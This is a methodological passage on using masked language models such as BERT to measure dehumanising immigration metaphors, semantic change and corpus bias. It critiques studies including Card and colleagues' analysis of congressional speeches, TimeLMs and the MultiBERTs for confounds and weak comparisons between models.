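Card and colleagues used this method in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*. They used a classifier built on RoBERTa to pick out about 200,000 speeches on immigration from 17 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1880 and 2020. Earlier scholars had described metaphors that liken immigrants to animals or freight, but politicians rarely make such comparisons openly. Apart from very common words such as "flood" and "tide", Card and colleagues found few examples as explicit as one congressman's 1902 statement that Chinese immigrants were "swarming like vermin". So they looked for sentences that would still make sense if the immigrants were animals or goods.

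They replaced each mention of immigrants, such as "foreigners" or "German laborers", with a blank and added up the probabilities BERT gave to metaphor words there. Their score is this total averaged over a group of speeches. The metaphors fall into six categories: animals, cargo, disease, floods and tides, machines, and vermin. To build each word list, they started with a few obvious words, used word embeddings to find similar ones, and kept those that appear whole in BERT's vocabulary.

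In one sentence that scored high for cargo, the speaker urges Congress "to prevent the dumping of undesirable [MASK] into this country". The speaker talks about the dumping of manufactured products earlier in the sentence, so the comparison between people and goods is the speaker's own. A sentence that scored high for animals includes the phrase "the herding of these [MASK] into stockades".

The table gives the ratio of the first group's average probability to the second's, for all six categories combined.

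| Groups compared | Period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Republicans and by Democrats | Two decades to 2020 | 1.6 |
| Mentions of Chinese and of European immigrants | Late 19th and early 20th centuries | 1.4 |
| Mentions of Mexican and of European immigrants | Two decades to 2020 | 1.9 |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Republicans also scored higher in most individual categories. When Card and colleagues compared European immigrants with those from Latin America as a whole, they found no significant difference. The ratios don't show how common the metaphors are, since a ratio of 1.6 could mean 0.8% against 0.5% or 16% against 10%.

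To check the method, three of the researchers read a sample of sentences with the mention hidden and judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill the blank. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the logarithms of BERT's probabilities, so the two share about 53% of their variation. The correlation is good evidence that BERT can identify contexts where an animal word would fit.

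But the check covers only one of the six categories, and a sentence can fit an animal word without demeaning anyone. The sentence about herding people into stockades would score just as high if the speaker were protesting against it. The method also misses the most open insults, because a speaker who says "these vermin" without naming immigrants gives the researchers no mention to hide.

### What else could produce the difference

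When BERT fills a blank in a speech from 1885, its probabilities reflect how well each word fits the sentence by the standards of its training text, most of which was written much later. That year, for example, Congress passed a law against the "importation and migration" of foreigners under labour contracts. Today people mostly import goods, so BERT may give a word like "cargo" a high probability after "the importation of", although the phrase was ordinary legal language for bringing in workers. A high probability therefore doesn't show whether the legislators who used the phrase thought of the workers as goods.

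The comparison by nationality has another problem, because hiding the mention doesn't always hide the nationality. According to the project's code repository, *us immigration speeches* (Card, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the researchers selected sentences that mention both immigrants and the relevant group. In a sentence such as "Thousands of [MASK] cross the border from Mexico", the word "Mexico" is still part of BERT's input. If BERT associates Mexico more than Germany with livestock or freight, mentions of Mexican immigrants will score higher even when politicians describe both groups in the same way. Replacing every country name with a neutral phrase such as "that country" would show how much of the 1.9 depends on this. The problem affects the party comparison less, since Republicans and Democrats mention Mexico almost equally often when they talk about immigration.

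Topic affects both comparisons. Card and colleagues counted words and found that Republicans talk more about crime and legality, using words such as "smuggling", while Democrats talk more about families. "They were smuggling [MASK] in trucks" is a good context for cargo words because smugglers carry cargo, but it also literally describes something that happens to migrants. A party that talks more about smuggling will therefore score higher for cargo, even if its members never use a metaphor.

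Sentence length can have a similar effect. An animal could fill the blank in "We must protect [MASK]." but almost certainly not in "We must protect [MASK] and their children from dishonest employers." If one group's sentences are shorter, more of them will leave it unclear whether the blank refers to a person. The grammatical position of the blank matters too. After "these", BERT mostly predicts plural nouns, and before "families" it mostly predicts words that can describe a family. The predictions for two groups can therefore differ just because speakers refer to one with a noun, as in "Mexicans", and to the other with an adjective, as in "Italian families".

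Transcripts can also differ in quality. The repository shows that the researchers discarded one day of corrupted speeches and repaired false breaks that split long sentences. For recent sessions, they used a different set of transcripts and removed apostrophes, hyphens and speakers' names to make it more like the older set. This reduces artificial differences between the sources but also makes the recent text less like the text BERT learned from.

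All three ratios in the table compare groups within the same period, which is the best protection against changes in style and transcription. A Republican and a Democratic speech from 2015, for example, are both in modern English and were transcribed the same way. But in a graph of the scores from 1880 to 2020, a rise or fall could come from changes in legal vocabulary, sentence length or scanning errors.

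### How a few sentences can decide the average

Card and colleagues averaged the probabilities, but averaging the logarithms of those probabilities can give the opposite answer. Suppose two speakers each mention immigrants in ten sentences, and BERT gives animal words these invented probabilities.

| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of animal words | 40% in one sentence, 0.1% in the other nine | 1% in all ten sentences |
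| Average probability | 4.09% | 1% |
| Average log probability | −6.31 | −4.61 |
| Average log converted back to a probability | 0.18% | 1% |

Speaker A scores about four times as high as speaker B by average probability, but speaker B scores about 5.5 times as high as speaker A by average log probability. Without the 40% sentence, speaker A's average probability would fall to 0.1%, a tenth of speaker B's.

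Both averages are useful. The average probability better shows who produces more sentences that strongly suggest animals, which matters because one such sentence may do more harm than nine neutral ones can offset. The average logarithm describes a speaker's typical sentence, but it is also affected by tenfold changes in tiny probabilities, which few listeners would notice. The human ratings correlated with log probabilities, so they support the logarithmic scale more directly than the average that produced the 1.6.

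With thousands of mentions, a single sentence can't have this much influence, but a small share of the sentences can. Researchers could check for this by reporting both averages and the share of sentences above a fixed probability, such as 10%. They could also recalculate the ratio without the highest-scoring 1% of sentences. If the ratio fell from 1.6 to nearly 1, the difference between the parties would come almost entirely from how often they use a few striking phrases.

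The significance test used by Card and colleagues has a related weakness. It is a permutation test on the full set of mentions, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real one. If the labels are shuffled one mention at a time, the test treats every mention as independent, even though a senator who gives twenty speeches about smuggling contributes hundreds of similar sentences. Shuffling all of a speaker's mentions together between the parties would be a stricter test.

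### Controls for the comparison

A researcher could control for topic and length by pairing each Republican sentence with a Democratic one from the same year that has a similar length, the same subject (such as border enforcement) and a blank in the same grammatical position. But matching too closely, for example by requiring both sentences to contain "herding", would remove the metaphor from the comparison along with the differences in topic.

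A second control is to compare the word lists with random nouns. The repository contains a script that selects nouns from outside the lists for the metaphor analysis. This comparison is useful because BERT may assign a lower probability to words for people in one party's sentences, which would raise the probability of animals, furniture and weather alike. If random nouns were also 1.6 times as probable in Republican speeches, the difference would not be specific to animals or cargo.

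Another useful baseline is the same speakers' sentences about other people, such as farmers or veterans. Suppose the metaphor words are 1.6 times as probable for Republicans when the hidden mention is of immigrants, and 1.2 times as probable when it is of farmers. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.33, the part of the difference specific to immigrants. This is a twofold contrast between groups of sentences instead of single contexts. It cancels any feature of a party's style that affects both kinds of mention equally, but not topics that only come up with immigrants, such as the border, so it works best together with matching.

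Human ratings would be more informative if researchers collected them separately for each group. BERT could score every sentence from the 1880s, or every sentence about Mexico, too high and still show a correlation of 0.73 over the whole sample. Researchers could detect this by having raters judge a few hundred sentences from each group without knowing the party, the nationality or the date. If sentences with the same human rating get higher probabilities in one group than in another, that difference comes from the model.

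### Metaphors that a speaker quotes or rejects

A method that hides mentions of a group can't analyse texts that never name the group, and such texts are common on social media. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, therefore measured metaphors in 400,000 American tweets about immigration without filling in blanks. Mendelsohn had also worked on the study of congressional speeches.

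Their score for each tweet has two parts. For the first, GPT-4o, a large language model, picks out metaphorical words and assigns each to one of seven concepts: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities or war. This part is the number of such words divided by the logarithm of the tweet's length, so that long tweets don't score higher just for containing more words. The second part compares a vector for the whole tweet with the average vector of short example sentences such as "they flood in". This can detect a metaphor that runs through a tweet even when no single word is metaphorical.

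To test the score, Mendelsohn and Budak had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets. The judges often disagreed, with an alpha of 0.32, whereas the two researchers had reached 0.67 in a pilot. The researchers counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its judges did. A randomly chosen metaphorical tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen other tweet about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the whole-tweet comparison lowered this to 68%.

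Conservative authors scored higher than liberal ones for all seven concepts, most clearly for war and water and least for parasites, vermin and animals. Mendelsohn and Budak controlled for tweet length, month and the author's follower count. The differences remained when they also controlled for the issues each tweet discusses, such as security. This makes it less likely that topic explains the whole party difference in Congress, though tweets and speeches are very different kinds of text. They did not apply the fill-in-the-blank score to the same tweets, so their study can't show which method is more accurate.

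Liberals with more extreme views used more metaphors of animals, vermin and parasites than moderate liberals did. To find out why, Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each concept. Some users meant the metaphor in earnest, for example when they called migrants a wave. Others wrote that the authorities "hunt them like animals", quoted politicians to condemn them, or turned the metaphor against their opponents. A metaphor score therefore doesn't measure hostility. BERT's probabilities have the same limitation, since animal words also fit the blank when a politician condemns the caging of immigrants. Human readers could label the highest-scoring sentences as endorsing, quoting or rejecting the metaphor, and researchers could then compare the parties using only the sentences that endorse it.

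### Changes in the meaning of a word

The same approach can show how a word's use has changed. If "plane" appears mostly where "line" or "surface" would fit in old books, and mostly where "aircraft" would fit in new ones, its meaning has probably changed. Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, turned this idea into a score. He first trained a BERT model further on the texts from both periods together, so that one model fills the blanks for both. The calculation then has four steps:

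1. Take up to 4,000 occurrences of the word, hide it in each, and give the model up to 50 tokens on either side.
2. Record the five most probable fillers for each occurrence, leaving out pieces of words and very common words such as "the".
3. For each period, work out what share of all the recorded fillers each word makes up.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

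If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used to compare BERT's predictions with word frequencies. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the periods have no fillers in common. For example, suppose that "line" makes up 80% of the fillers in the first period and 20% in the second, and that "jet" makes up the rest. The divergence is then 0.28.

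Card found that these raw scores depend strongly on how common the word is. Sampling noise explains at least part of this. A word that occurs ten times in a period yields only 50 fillers, so "road" may appear in one period's list and "path" in the other's by chance, even if the meaning hasn't changed. With thousands of occurrences, these chance differences mostly average out.

He therefore calculated the same score for 10,000 random words and compared each target only with those between half and twice as common as the target. The final score is the share of these words whose raw score is no higher than the target's. "Plane" got 0.97, so its fillers changed at least as much as those of 97% of similarly common words.

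This rescaling also provides a baseline that the study of immigration speeches lacks. If new punctuation, longer sentences or scanning errors change the fillers of all similarly common words to the same extent, a word's position among them stays the same. But the final score shows only that position, so about half the words will always score above 0.5, however much or little the language changed between the two periods.

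Card compared the scores with human ratings of how much each word had changed. The table gives the rank correlations for five datasets. The last column shows results Montariol and colleagues published in 2021 for an older method, which compares separate word embeddings for the two periods.

| Dataset | Words | Fillers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1960s and 1990s | 96 | 0.535 | 0.347 |
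| English, 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 | 37 | 0.547 | 0.321 |
| German | 40 | 0.563 | 0.712 |
| Latin | 48 | 0.533 | 0.372 |
| Swedish | 31 | 0.310 | 0.631 |
| Average of the five | | 0.498 | 0.477 |

The new method did better in English and Latin and worse in German and Swedish, so the two averages are almost the same. Card had no satisfactory explanation for the differences between languages but suspected they came from the quality of the available models. The datasets are also small. With 37 words, a correlation of 0.547 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.74. Card used five fillers and the same frequency range throughout without tuning either, so the results don't come from trying many settings and keeping the best.

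Unlike most other methods, this one lets a reader see what changed. The fillers for "graft" went from "tree", "plant" and "stock" to "corruption", "bribery" and "fraud". The method works for "graft" even though BERT's vocabulary has no entry for it, because the word is always hidden. The fillers also help explain disagreements between the score and the human ratings. People ranked "ounce" 11th of the 37 words for change, while the method ranked it last. Its older fillers include "hour", "acre" and "dollars", and its newer ones are mostly weights and lengths. Its use does seem to have narrowed, but Card found that the change was smaller than usual for words of similar frequency.

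The method measures changes in a word's surroundings, which can happen without any change in its meaning. If one period's corpus contains more farming manuals and the other's more newspapers, the fillers for "field" may move from "pasture" to "profession", even if both senses existed all along. Card partly addressed this by grouping fillers that tend to appear together into senses. In the texts from 1810 to 1860, the aircraft sense of "plane" appeared only twice, and both cases seem to be errors. The geometric sense appeared in both periods but was much more common in the first. A sense that is missing from one period is better evidence of a new meaning than a change in how often two old senses appear relative to each other, which could reflect the choice of texts.

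### Asking a modern model about past years

Some researchers study the past without old texts by putting a date in the sentence. Bao used this method for four social changes, with the years from 1800 to 2019 as fillers. A typical sentence is "Most American people valued individualism in the year [MASK]." One change was women's entry into the workforce, for which Bao subtracted one sentence's log probabilities from another's to correct for BERT's bias toward round years. The other three studies compared white and Asian people at work, individualism and collectivism in American culture, and loose and tight social norms.

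The table shows how the difference between the two sentences changed from one round year to the next, in Bao's standardised units. The last two columns give the intraclass correlation, which measures how reliable the probabilities are. It would be 1 if all the models agreed.

| First sentence minus second | 1800 to 1900 | 1900 to 2000 | Reliability of one model | Reliability of 12 models averaged |
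|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women at work | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| White and Asian people at work | 0.13 | −0.96 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Individualism and collectivism | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Loose and tight norms | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

All of the twentieth-century changes are significant, and none of the nineteenth-century ones are. For white and Asian people, −0.96 means that a year's probability in the first sentence, divided by its probability in the second, is only about a quarter as high for 2000 as for 1900. The directions match those that earlier studies found in historical texts. But single models have low reliability, so anyone who tried this with only one could easily get a different result.

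Bao also argues that the method can distinguish rises from falls, since two of the trends fall and two rise. This is weak evidence, because the direction depends on which sentence comes first in the subtraction. Subtracting men from women would turn the first fall into a rise. A better check would use pairs of sentences with no expected historical change, such as left-handed and right-handed people at work. If these also showed a clear trend in the twentieth century, the method would be measuring something other than beliefs about history.

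Google PAIR's comparison of jobs in 1908 and 2018 puts the year at the start of the sentence. The gap between "he" and "she" shrank about equally for every job from 1908 to 2018, so the later date moved BERT's predictions away from "he" in general without changing how the jobs compare with one another. Someone who charted only one job would see its gap shrink and might conclude that BERT had learned that job's history. The essay also suggests using a recent date as a prefix to reduce gender bias in a model's predictions, but warns that this could strengthen other unwanted associations.

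Both methods measure what present-day text implies about the past. Modern authors write about 1908 knowing how the twentieth century turned out. The perceptions of change that Bao measured agreed with the historical record in these four cases but may not in others. Such perceptions are still worth studying, since people may support a policy because of a change that never took place. The congressional study, by contrast, uses a modern model to interpret sentences from the time. Those sentences can contain evidence that nobody today remembers, whereas putting a year in a prompt adds no evidence from that year.

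## Comparing models trained on different bodies of text

Researchers can also keep the sentence fixed and change the model. They train one model on each corpus, give all the models the same sentence, and compare how they fill in the blank. If a model trained on one newspaper completes "Immigrants are [MASK]." differently from a model trained on another, the two newspapers may write about immigrants differently. But the difference may also come from the amount of training text, the order in which it was presented, or chance.

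Marquart, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Text Analysis and Deep Learning*, recommend training separate models when the language may have changed fundamentally between two texts, such as complete books or issues of a magazine. For the chapters of one book, they would train a single model and treat the chapters as different contexts. They also note that the outputs of separate models are easy to compare, because each is a set of probabilities over words. Word vectors from separately trained models have no common axes, so researchers have to map one set onto the other before comparing them.

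### Models for periods, outlets and communities

In *Living Machines*, Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020) looked for nineteenth-century sentences that describe machines as if they were alive. They fine-tuned BERT on books published before 1850, then on books from three later periods in turn, saving a copy of the model after each period. The first three of the four periods had about 1.3 billion words each, and the last had about 940 million. The table shows how the four copies complete "They were told that the [MASK] stopped working". The last column gives the probability of "machine" divided by that of "men", calculated from the published scores on the assumption that they are the inputs to softmax.

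| Latest books in training | Top five fillers | "machine" ÷ "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | man, prisoners, men, book, people | at most 0.46 |
| 1850–1875 | men, people, miners, engine, women | 0.04 |
| 1875–1890 | men, miners, machines, people, engine | 0.02 |
| 1890–1900 | mercury, machinery, machine, mine, mill | 1.30 |

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues call this a cherry-picked example. Machines become more prominent in the lists, but the ratio in the last column falls before rising more than fiftyfold in the final step. "Machine" can't have become fifty times as common relative to "men" within a decade or two, and writers are unlikely to have changed their view of machines so abruptly. For these reasons, and because "mercury" ranks first, the jump looks at least partly like an accident of this sentence or of the last round of training.

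The models were tested on sentences that people had labelled according to whether the machine mentioned seemed alive. The program hid the word for the machine and checked whether the models' predicted replacements were words for living things. On a scale where 1 is perfect, unmodified BERT scored 0.768, the model matched to each sentence's period 0.766, and the pre-1850 model 0.786. The differences were not statistically significant. Training on text from the right period therefore did not measurably improve the results, though a test that only separates living from lifeless things would miss subtler changes.

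In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) did the same for Twitter over much shorter periods. They trained RoBERTa further on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with another 4.2 million tweets. The table shows the top three fillers for two of their example sentences.

| Latest tweets in training | "I keep forgetting to bring a [MASK]." | "So glad I'm [MASK] vaccinated." |
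|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | bag, purse, charger | not, getting, self |
| April–June 2020 | mask, bag, purse | not, getting, fully |
| July–September 2020 | mask, bag, purse | not, getting, fully |
| October–December 2020 | bag, purse, charger | not, getting, fully |
| January–March 2021 | purse, charger, bag | getting, not, fully |
| April–June 2021 | bag, charger, lighter | fully, getting, not |
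| July–September 2021 | charger, bag, purse | fully, getting, not |
| October–December 2021 | bag, lighter, charger | fully, getting, not |

The rise of "fully" fits the course of the vaccination campaign. It is harder to explain why "mask" leads for two quarters and then drops out of the top three in late 2020, when many places still required masks. We can't determine from the lists whether people stopped forgetting their masks or stopped tweeting about it, or whether the update changed the order of a few words with close probabilities.

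Loureiro and colleagues tested the models on tweets held out of training. The early-2020 model's pseudo-perplexity was 4.52 on tweets from its own quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021, about 14% higher. This is good evidence that the models as a whole keep up with changes on Twitter, but it doesn't validate the fillers for any particular sentence.

In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022) trained one model, TempoBERT, on texts that each begin with a marker for their date, rather than a separate model for each period. A user can fill the same blank with different dates in front, or hide the date and have the model predict it. Rosin and colleagues used the predicted dates to detect changes in meaning, since a word's use has probably changed if the model can easily date sentences that contain it. Their results had a correlation of 0.637 with ratings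 by members of an online Liverpool Football Club forum of how much the meanings of 97 words had changed, against 0.490 for the best earlier method.

Part of that lead may come from tuning, since they chose the training settings separately for each dataset. The measure is also affected by anything that helps date a sentence, such as a new player's name, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. On 37 English words over two centuries, comparing word vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.467, which was better than guessing dates. Card's fillers later reached 0.547 on the same words.

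Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2022) compared ten US news outlets by fine-tuning a separate BERT model on text from each. According to the summary in Wald and Pfahler's *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023), Guo and colleagues took every two-word phrase that appeared in all ten outlets and hid the word before or after it. They turned each model's ten most probable words for the gap into vectors and used the distance between two outlets' vectors as a measure of relative bias.

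A distance shows that two outlets differ, but not whether the difference is a bias. In an earlier study, *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) trained one set of word embeddings on left-wing outlets and another on right-wing ones. Only 31% of the words whose vectors differed most could introduce bias. The proportion may be different for fillers, but they too can differ because of the outlets' subjects, regions and house styles.

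Online communities are harder to model because they produce less text and more slang. Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa, on three Reddit forums about technology, gaming and World of Warcraft. Perplexity on World of Warcraft posts fell from 1,183 to 19. But when the researchers hid slang words in example sentences, the fine-tuned models almost never predicted the missing words. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the World of Warcraft model scored 0.019, below the unmodified model's 0.064.

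Some of the wrong answers were close. When the hidden word was "gank" (ambush), in a sentence about players ready to gank anyone they met, the World of Warcraft model predicted "kill" and the technology model predicted "help". The test counts near-synonyms as wrong, and a model can't predict a slang word that its tokenizer splits into pieces. The fall in perplexity is also difficult to interpret. Most words in a gaming post are ordinary English, so slang alone can hardly explain a starting value of 1,183. Much of the improvement may come from learning the format of the posts.

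### What a difference in probability contains

Within one model, the log probability of a filler is a context term plus the model's context-free preference for the word, minus the logarithm of the normaliser. The gap between two models for the same filler w in the same context c is therefore

log P₂(w | c) − log P₁(w | c) = Δ(context term) + Δf_w − Δ log Z(c)

where Δ means model 2's value minus model 1's. Only the context term can contain the association. Δf_w is the change in the preference for the word in every context, and Δ log Z(c) depends on all the other words in the vocabulary. If model 2 has learned several new words that suit the blank, the old ones lose probability even if their own scores stay the same.

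When two models are compared, f_w does not cancel, because fine-tuning changes it. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers and examined the part of the context-free preference that comes from the bias b_LN. Fine-tuning raised its rank correlation with word frequency in the abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62. So a word that is common in one newspaper will tend to gain probability in that newspaper's model, whatever the sentence is about. The same probably holds for BERT, which has the same bias term.

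The next table gives invented probabilities for models trained on two newspapers. The second newspaper uses "dangerous" much more often, and its model's context-free preference for the word is higher by log 4. The associations are the same in both models.

| Sentence | Filler | Newspaper 1 | Newspaper 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolves are [MASK]." | dangerous | 4.0% | 12.0% | 3.0 |
| "Wolves are [MASK]." | harmless | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.75 |
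| "Dogs are [MASK]." | dangerous | 1.0% | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| "Dogs are [MASK]." | harmless | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.9 |

The first row is misleading on its own because it suggests that the second newspaper presents wolves as more dangerous. Simpler comparisons don't settle the matter, because they point in opposite directions. "Dangerous" is 5 times as probable as "harmless" for wolves in the first model and 20 times in the second, which looks like a rise. But "dangerous" is 4 times as probable for wolves as for dogs in the first model and only 3.3 times in the second, which looks like a fall.

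The twofold contrast within each model removes both distortions:

- Newspaper 1: log(4.0 / 1.0) − log(0.8 / 2.0) = 1.39 + 0.92 = 2.30
- Newspaper 2: log(12.0 / 3.6) − log(0.6 / 1.8) = 1.20 + 1.10 = 2.30

The tripled probability is not specific to wolves. The second newspaper may still describe things in general as more dangerous, which would be worth knowing, but counting the word "dangerous" in its text would show that more directly.

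Wald and Pfahler apply the same reasoning to generated text. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model, separately on discussions from six online communities and had programs rate the sentiment and toxicity of the models' replies to prompts about different groups of people. Because some communities are ruder than others about everything, they mostly compare how much each model's ratings differ between groups of people, rather than comparing the ratings directly.

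TempoBERT uses the same f_w for all dates, so f_w cancels when a researcher compares one filler under two dates. But the date marker is part of the context, and the model can learn from it that "telephone" is more common in recent text. The context term then includes this change in frequency, and the researcher still needs a second filler and a second sentence to remove it.

A twofold contrast doesn't correct for differences in confidence between models. If longer training made all of the second model's context terms 1.5 times as large, its contrast for wolves would be 3.45 instead of 2.30. Every other contrast would also grow by half, including those about tables and chairs, so computing a few hundred contrasts unrelated to the question would reveal the difference in scale.

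### Earlier training, corpus size and order

Fine-tuned models keep much of what they learned in earlier training. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, the correlation with word frequency in GPT-2's original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73 and stayed higher than the correlation with the new abstracts. The *Living Machines* model for books before 1850 also started as a BERT trained on modern Wikipedia. A filler that all the period models give may therefore come from the books or from Wikipedia. Training each model from scratch would avoid this ambiguity, but none of the four periods has half as much text as the original BERT's training corpus.

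The amount of new text affects how far training moves a model from the original BERT. Kruk and colleagues had 43,851 posts about gaming but only about 13,500 for each of the other forums. Wald and Pfahler's datasets range from 1.5 to 2.8 million examples. A model trained on little new text stays close to the original, so two such models stay close to each other. In a study that measures the distance between outlets, two small newspapers could therefore seem to agree just because neither had enough text to change BERT much.

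Loureiro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more text from that of newer text. They trained an extra model with twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, to match the total used for the fourth-quarter model. On tweets from the fourth quarter, the ordinary third-quarter model had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.565, the one with extra tweets 4.534, and the fourth-quarter model 4.463. About 30% of the improvement came from more tweets and the rest from newer ones. This split is approximate because it rests on a single comparison with one model of each kind, but few other studies include such a control.

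When models are trained on the periods in sequence, each later model has also had more training, so the models would differ even if the language had not changed. The last Twitter model predicts tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the model from early 2020 does (4.467 against 4.521), so its fillers reflect the whole two years, not just the last quarter.

The order of the training text also matters. Loureiro and colleagues trained another model on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 at once, so that it was trained on the same number of tweets as the last of the quarterly models. Compared with that quarterly model, its pseudo-perplexity was 3.3% lower on the earliest tweets and 0.6% higher on the latest. These differences are small, but they are averages over all kinds of words, and individual fillers could differ much more.

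Starting every model from the same original, as Guo and colleagues did for news outlets, removes the effect of training order. If a study needs to train in sequence, the researcher could also run the sequence backwards. A trend that follows the dates should keep its direction when the 1890s come first, while a trend caused by additional training should reverse.

### Vocabulary and unfamiliar sentences

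Coll Ardanuy and colleagues kept BERT's original tokenizer for all four periods so that they could compare the models without further adjustment. This is the right choice for the comparison, but the tokenizer splits old words that modern text rarely uses. The Twitter models have trouble with new words instead. They continue training from RoBERTa, whose vocabulary dates from 2019, before the word "COVID" existed, so their top-k lists can't include it even for text from the middle of the pandemic.

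Models with separate tokenizers are harder to compare. One model may have a single token for a word that the other splits, so we would be comparing the probability of a whole word with that of a fragment. The twofold contrast doesn't correct this. The simplest solution is to use only fillers that are single tokens in both models. Rosin and colleagues instead added their target words to TempoBERT's vocabulary, but the model then has to learn the new tokens from the new texts alone, and the football forum's texts came to about 20 million tokens.

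A sentence can also be natural in one corpus but strange in another. "Most men prioritize career goals" would fit a magazine article better than a tweet or a novel from 1840. When a sentence is unfamiliar or vague, the model's predictions may depend more on word frequency, which can make an association look weaker.

The *Living Machines* example may show this. In the 1850–1875 model, the top filler is about 26 times as probable as the ninth. In the pre-1850 model, it is only 3.4 times as probable, and the fillers include "book", "air" and "water". Writers before 1850 may rarely have said that something "stopped working". But the ratio is just as low in the 1890–1900 model, so unfamiliar wording can't be the only reason for a flat ranking.

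Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by using only phrases that appeared in all ten outlets, although a phrase may still be far more common in one outlet than in another. Wald and Pfahler wrote prompts in the style of social media posts. For hand-written templates, a researcher can compute the pseudo-perplexity of the words outside the blank in each model and choose templates that score about the same in all of them.

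### Models that differ by chance

Models trained on the same text can still give different results. Bao's 12 models include the four original versions of BERT (smaller and larger, with and without capital letters), all trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles. For "[MASK] is a nurse." and the equivalent sentences for the other 49 occupations, their scores correlate with the real share of male workers at 0.47, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.66. If the four models had been trained on different corpora, a researcher might have wrongly attributed this spread to the corpora.

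These four models differ in design. Isolating the effect of chance requires training the same design on the same text with different seeds, the random numbers that set a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The 25 copies of BERT that Elazar and colleagues compared, known as the MultiBERTs, differ only in this way. Computing an association score in all 25 shows how much the score varies for reasons unrelated to the text. If its standard deviation were 0.3, the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of 0.42, and chance could plausibly explain gaps of up to about 0.8.

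Models fine-tuned from one original share their starting values, and Kruk and colleagues argue that this protects their comparison from random differences at the start. Sharing these values removes a large source of chance variation, but the order of the new examples and other details of training are still random. Fine-tuning each model several times would measure the remaining variation. This is often practical. Rosin and colleagues' best models, for example, took between 30 minutes and 4 hours to train on four graphics cards.

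Bao uses the intraclass correlation to report how well the 12 models agree in each of 15 studies. In eight of the studies, the reliability of a single model was between 0.14 and 0.36, while the reliability of the 12-model average was between 0.67 and 0.87. These eight include the studies of occupations (0.28 for a single model), of the association of men with maths (0.36), and of racial stereotypes about masculinity (0.19). In the other seven, the reliability of a single model was between 0.52 and 0.69.

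The low figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about associations. Bao calculated them from raw log probabilities and required the actual values to match, so a model that gives every filler a lower probability counts as disagreeing. The high figures may overstate the agreement, because all 12 models in the attitude studies could give "like" a higher probability than "dislike" without having similar associations for flowers or insects. Agreement between the models' twofold contrasts would be more informative.

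Averaging models improves reliability. If one model has reliability r, the average of 12 has a reliability of about 12r / (1 + 11r), which turns 0.14 into 0.66. A comparison that uses one model per corpus has only the single-model reliability. Bao's remedy of averaging models trained on different texts can't be used here, because the study is about the difference between the texts. The researcher has to average several models for each corpus.

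### Putting bias scores on one scale

A test built from sentence pairs might seem to avoid these difficulties, since every model gets the same pairs. *Bias Beyond English* argues that the usual CrowS-Pairs score supports comparisons within a model but not between models, because differences in design and training data affect the size of their predictions. It proposes a Normalized Bias Score:

NBS = average of |S − S′| ÷ average of |S + S′| / 2

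S and S′ are the summed log probabilities of the shared words in the two sentences of a pair. The numerator averages over the pairs in one language, and the denominator averages over the pairs in all the languages tested. A score of 0 means that swapping one group for another never changes the predictions.

Dividing by the typical size of S creates a new problem, because it makes a model look less biased when its predictions are poor. Suppose a model gives the two sentences S values of −40 and −44, and a model that predicts text less well gives them −80 and −84. In both models, the shared words are e⁴, or about 55, times as probable with one group as with the other. Yet with this pair alone, the score is 4 / 42 = 0.095 for the better model and 4 / 82 = 0.049 for the worse one.

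*Bias Beyond English* reports that Qwen 2.5, a left-to-right model, had a bias score of 26.4 in Chinese, which it handles well, and 13.0 in Thai, which it doesn't officially support. The paper attributes the low Thai score to the model's poor grasp of the language, not to an absence of bias.

The published comparison also uses log probabilities for the two masked models but raw scores, taken before softmax, for the four left-to-right models. Adding 10 to all of a model's raw scores would change the denominator without changing any probability. The masked models' higher English averages (37 and 47, against 8 to 18 for the others) are therefore weak evidence that they are more biased.

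The absolute value in the numerator also discards the direction of the preference. A model that always favoured the stereotype could get the same score as one that always favoured its opposite. The original CrowS-Pairs percentage keeps the direction but ignores the size, so it makes sense to report both scores.

Another way to normalise is to compare an association with others in the same model, much as Card ranks a word's change among those of similarly common words. A researcher could compute the twofold contrast for wolves and dogs, then for 1,000 random pairs of animals with the same two fillers. If the wolf-dog contrast is larger than 90% of the others in each newspaper's model, it is equally unusual in both, even if one model's predictions are more confident overall.

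### Placebo splits and direct counts

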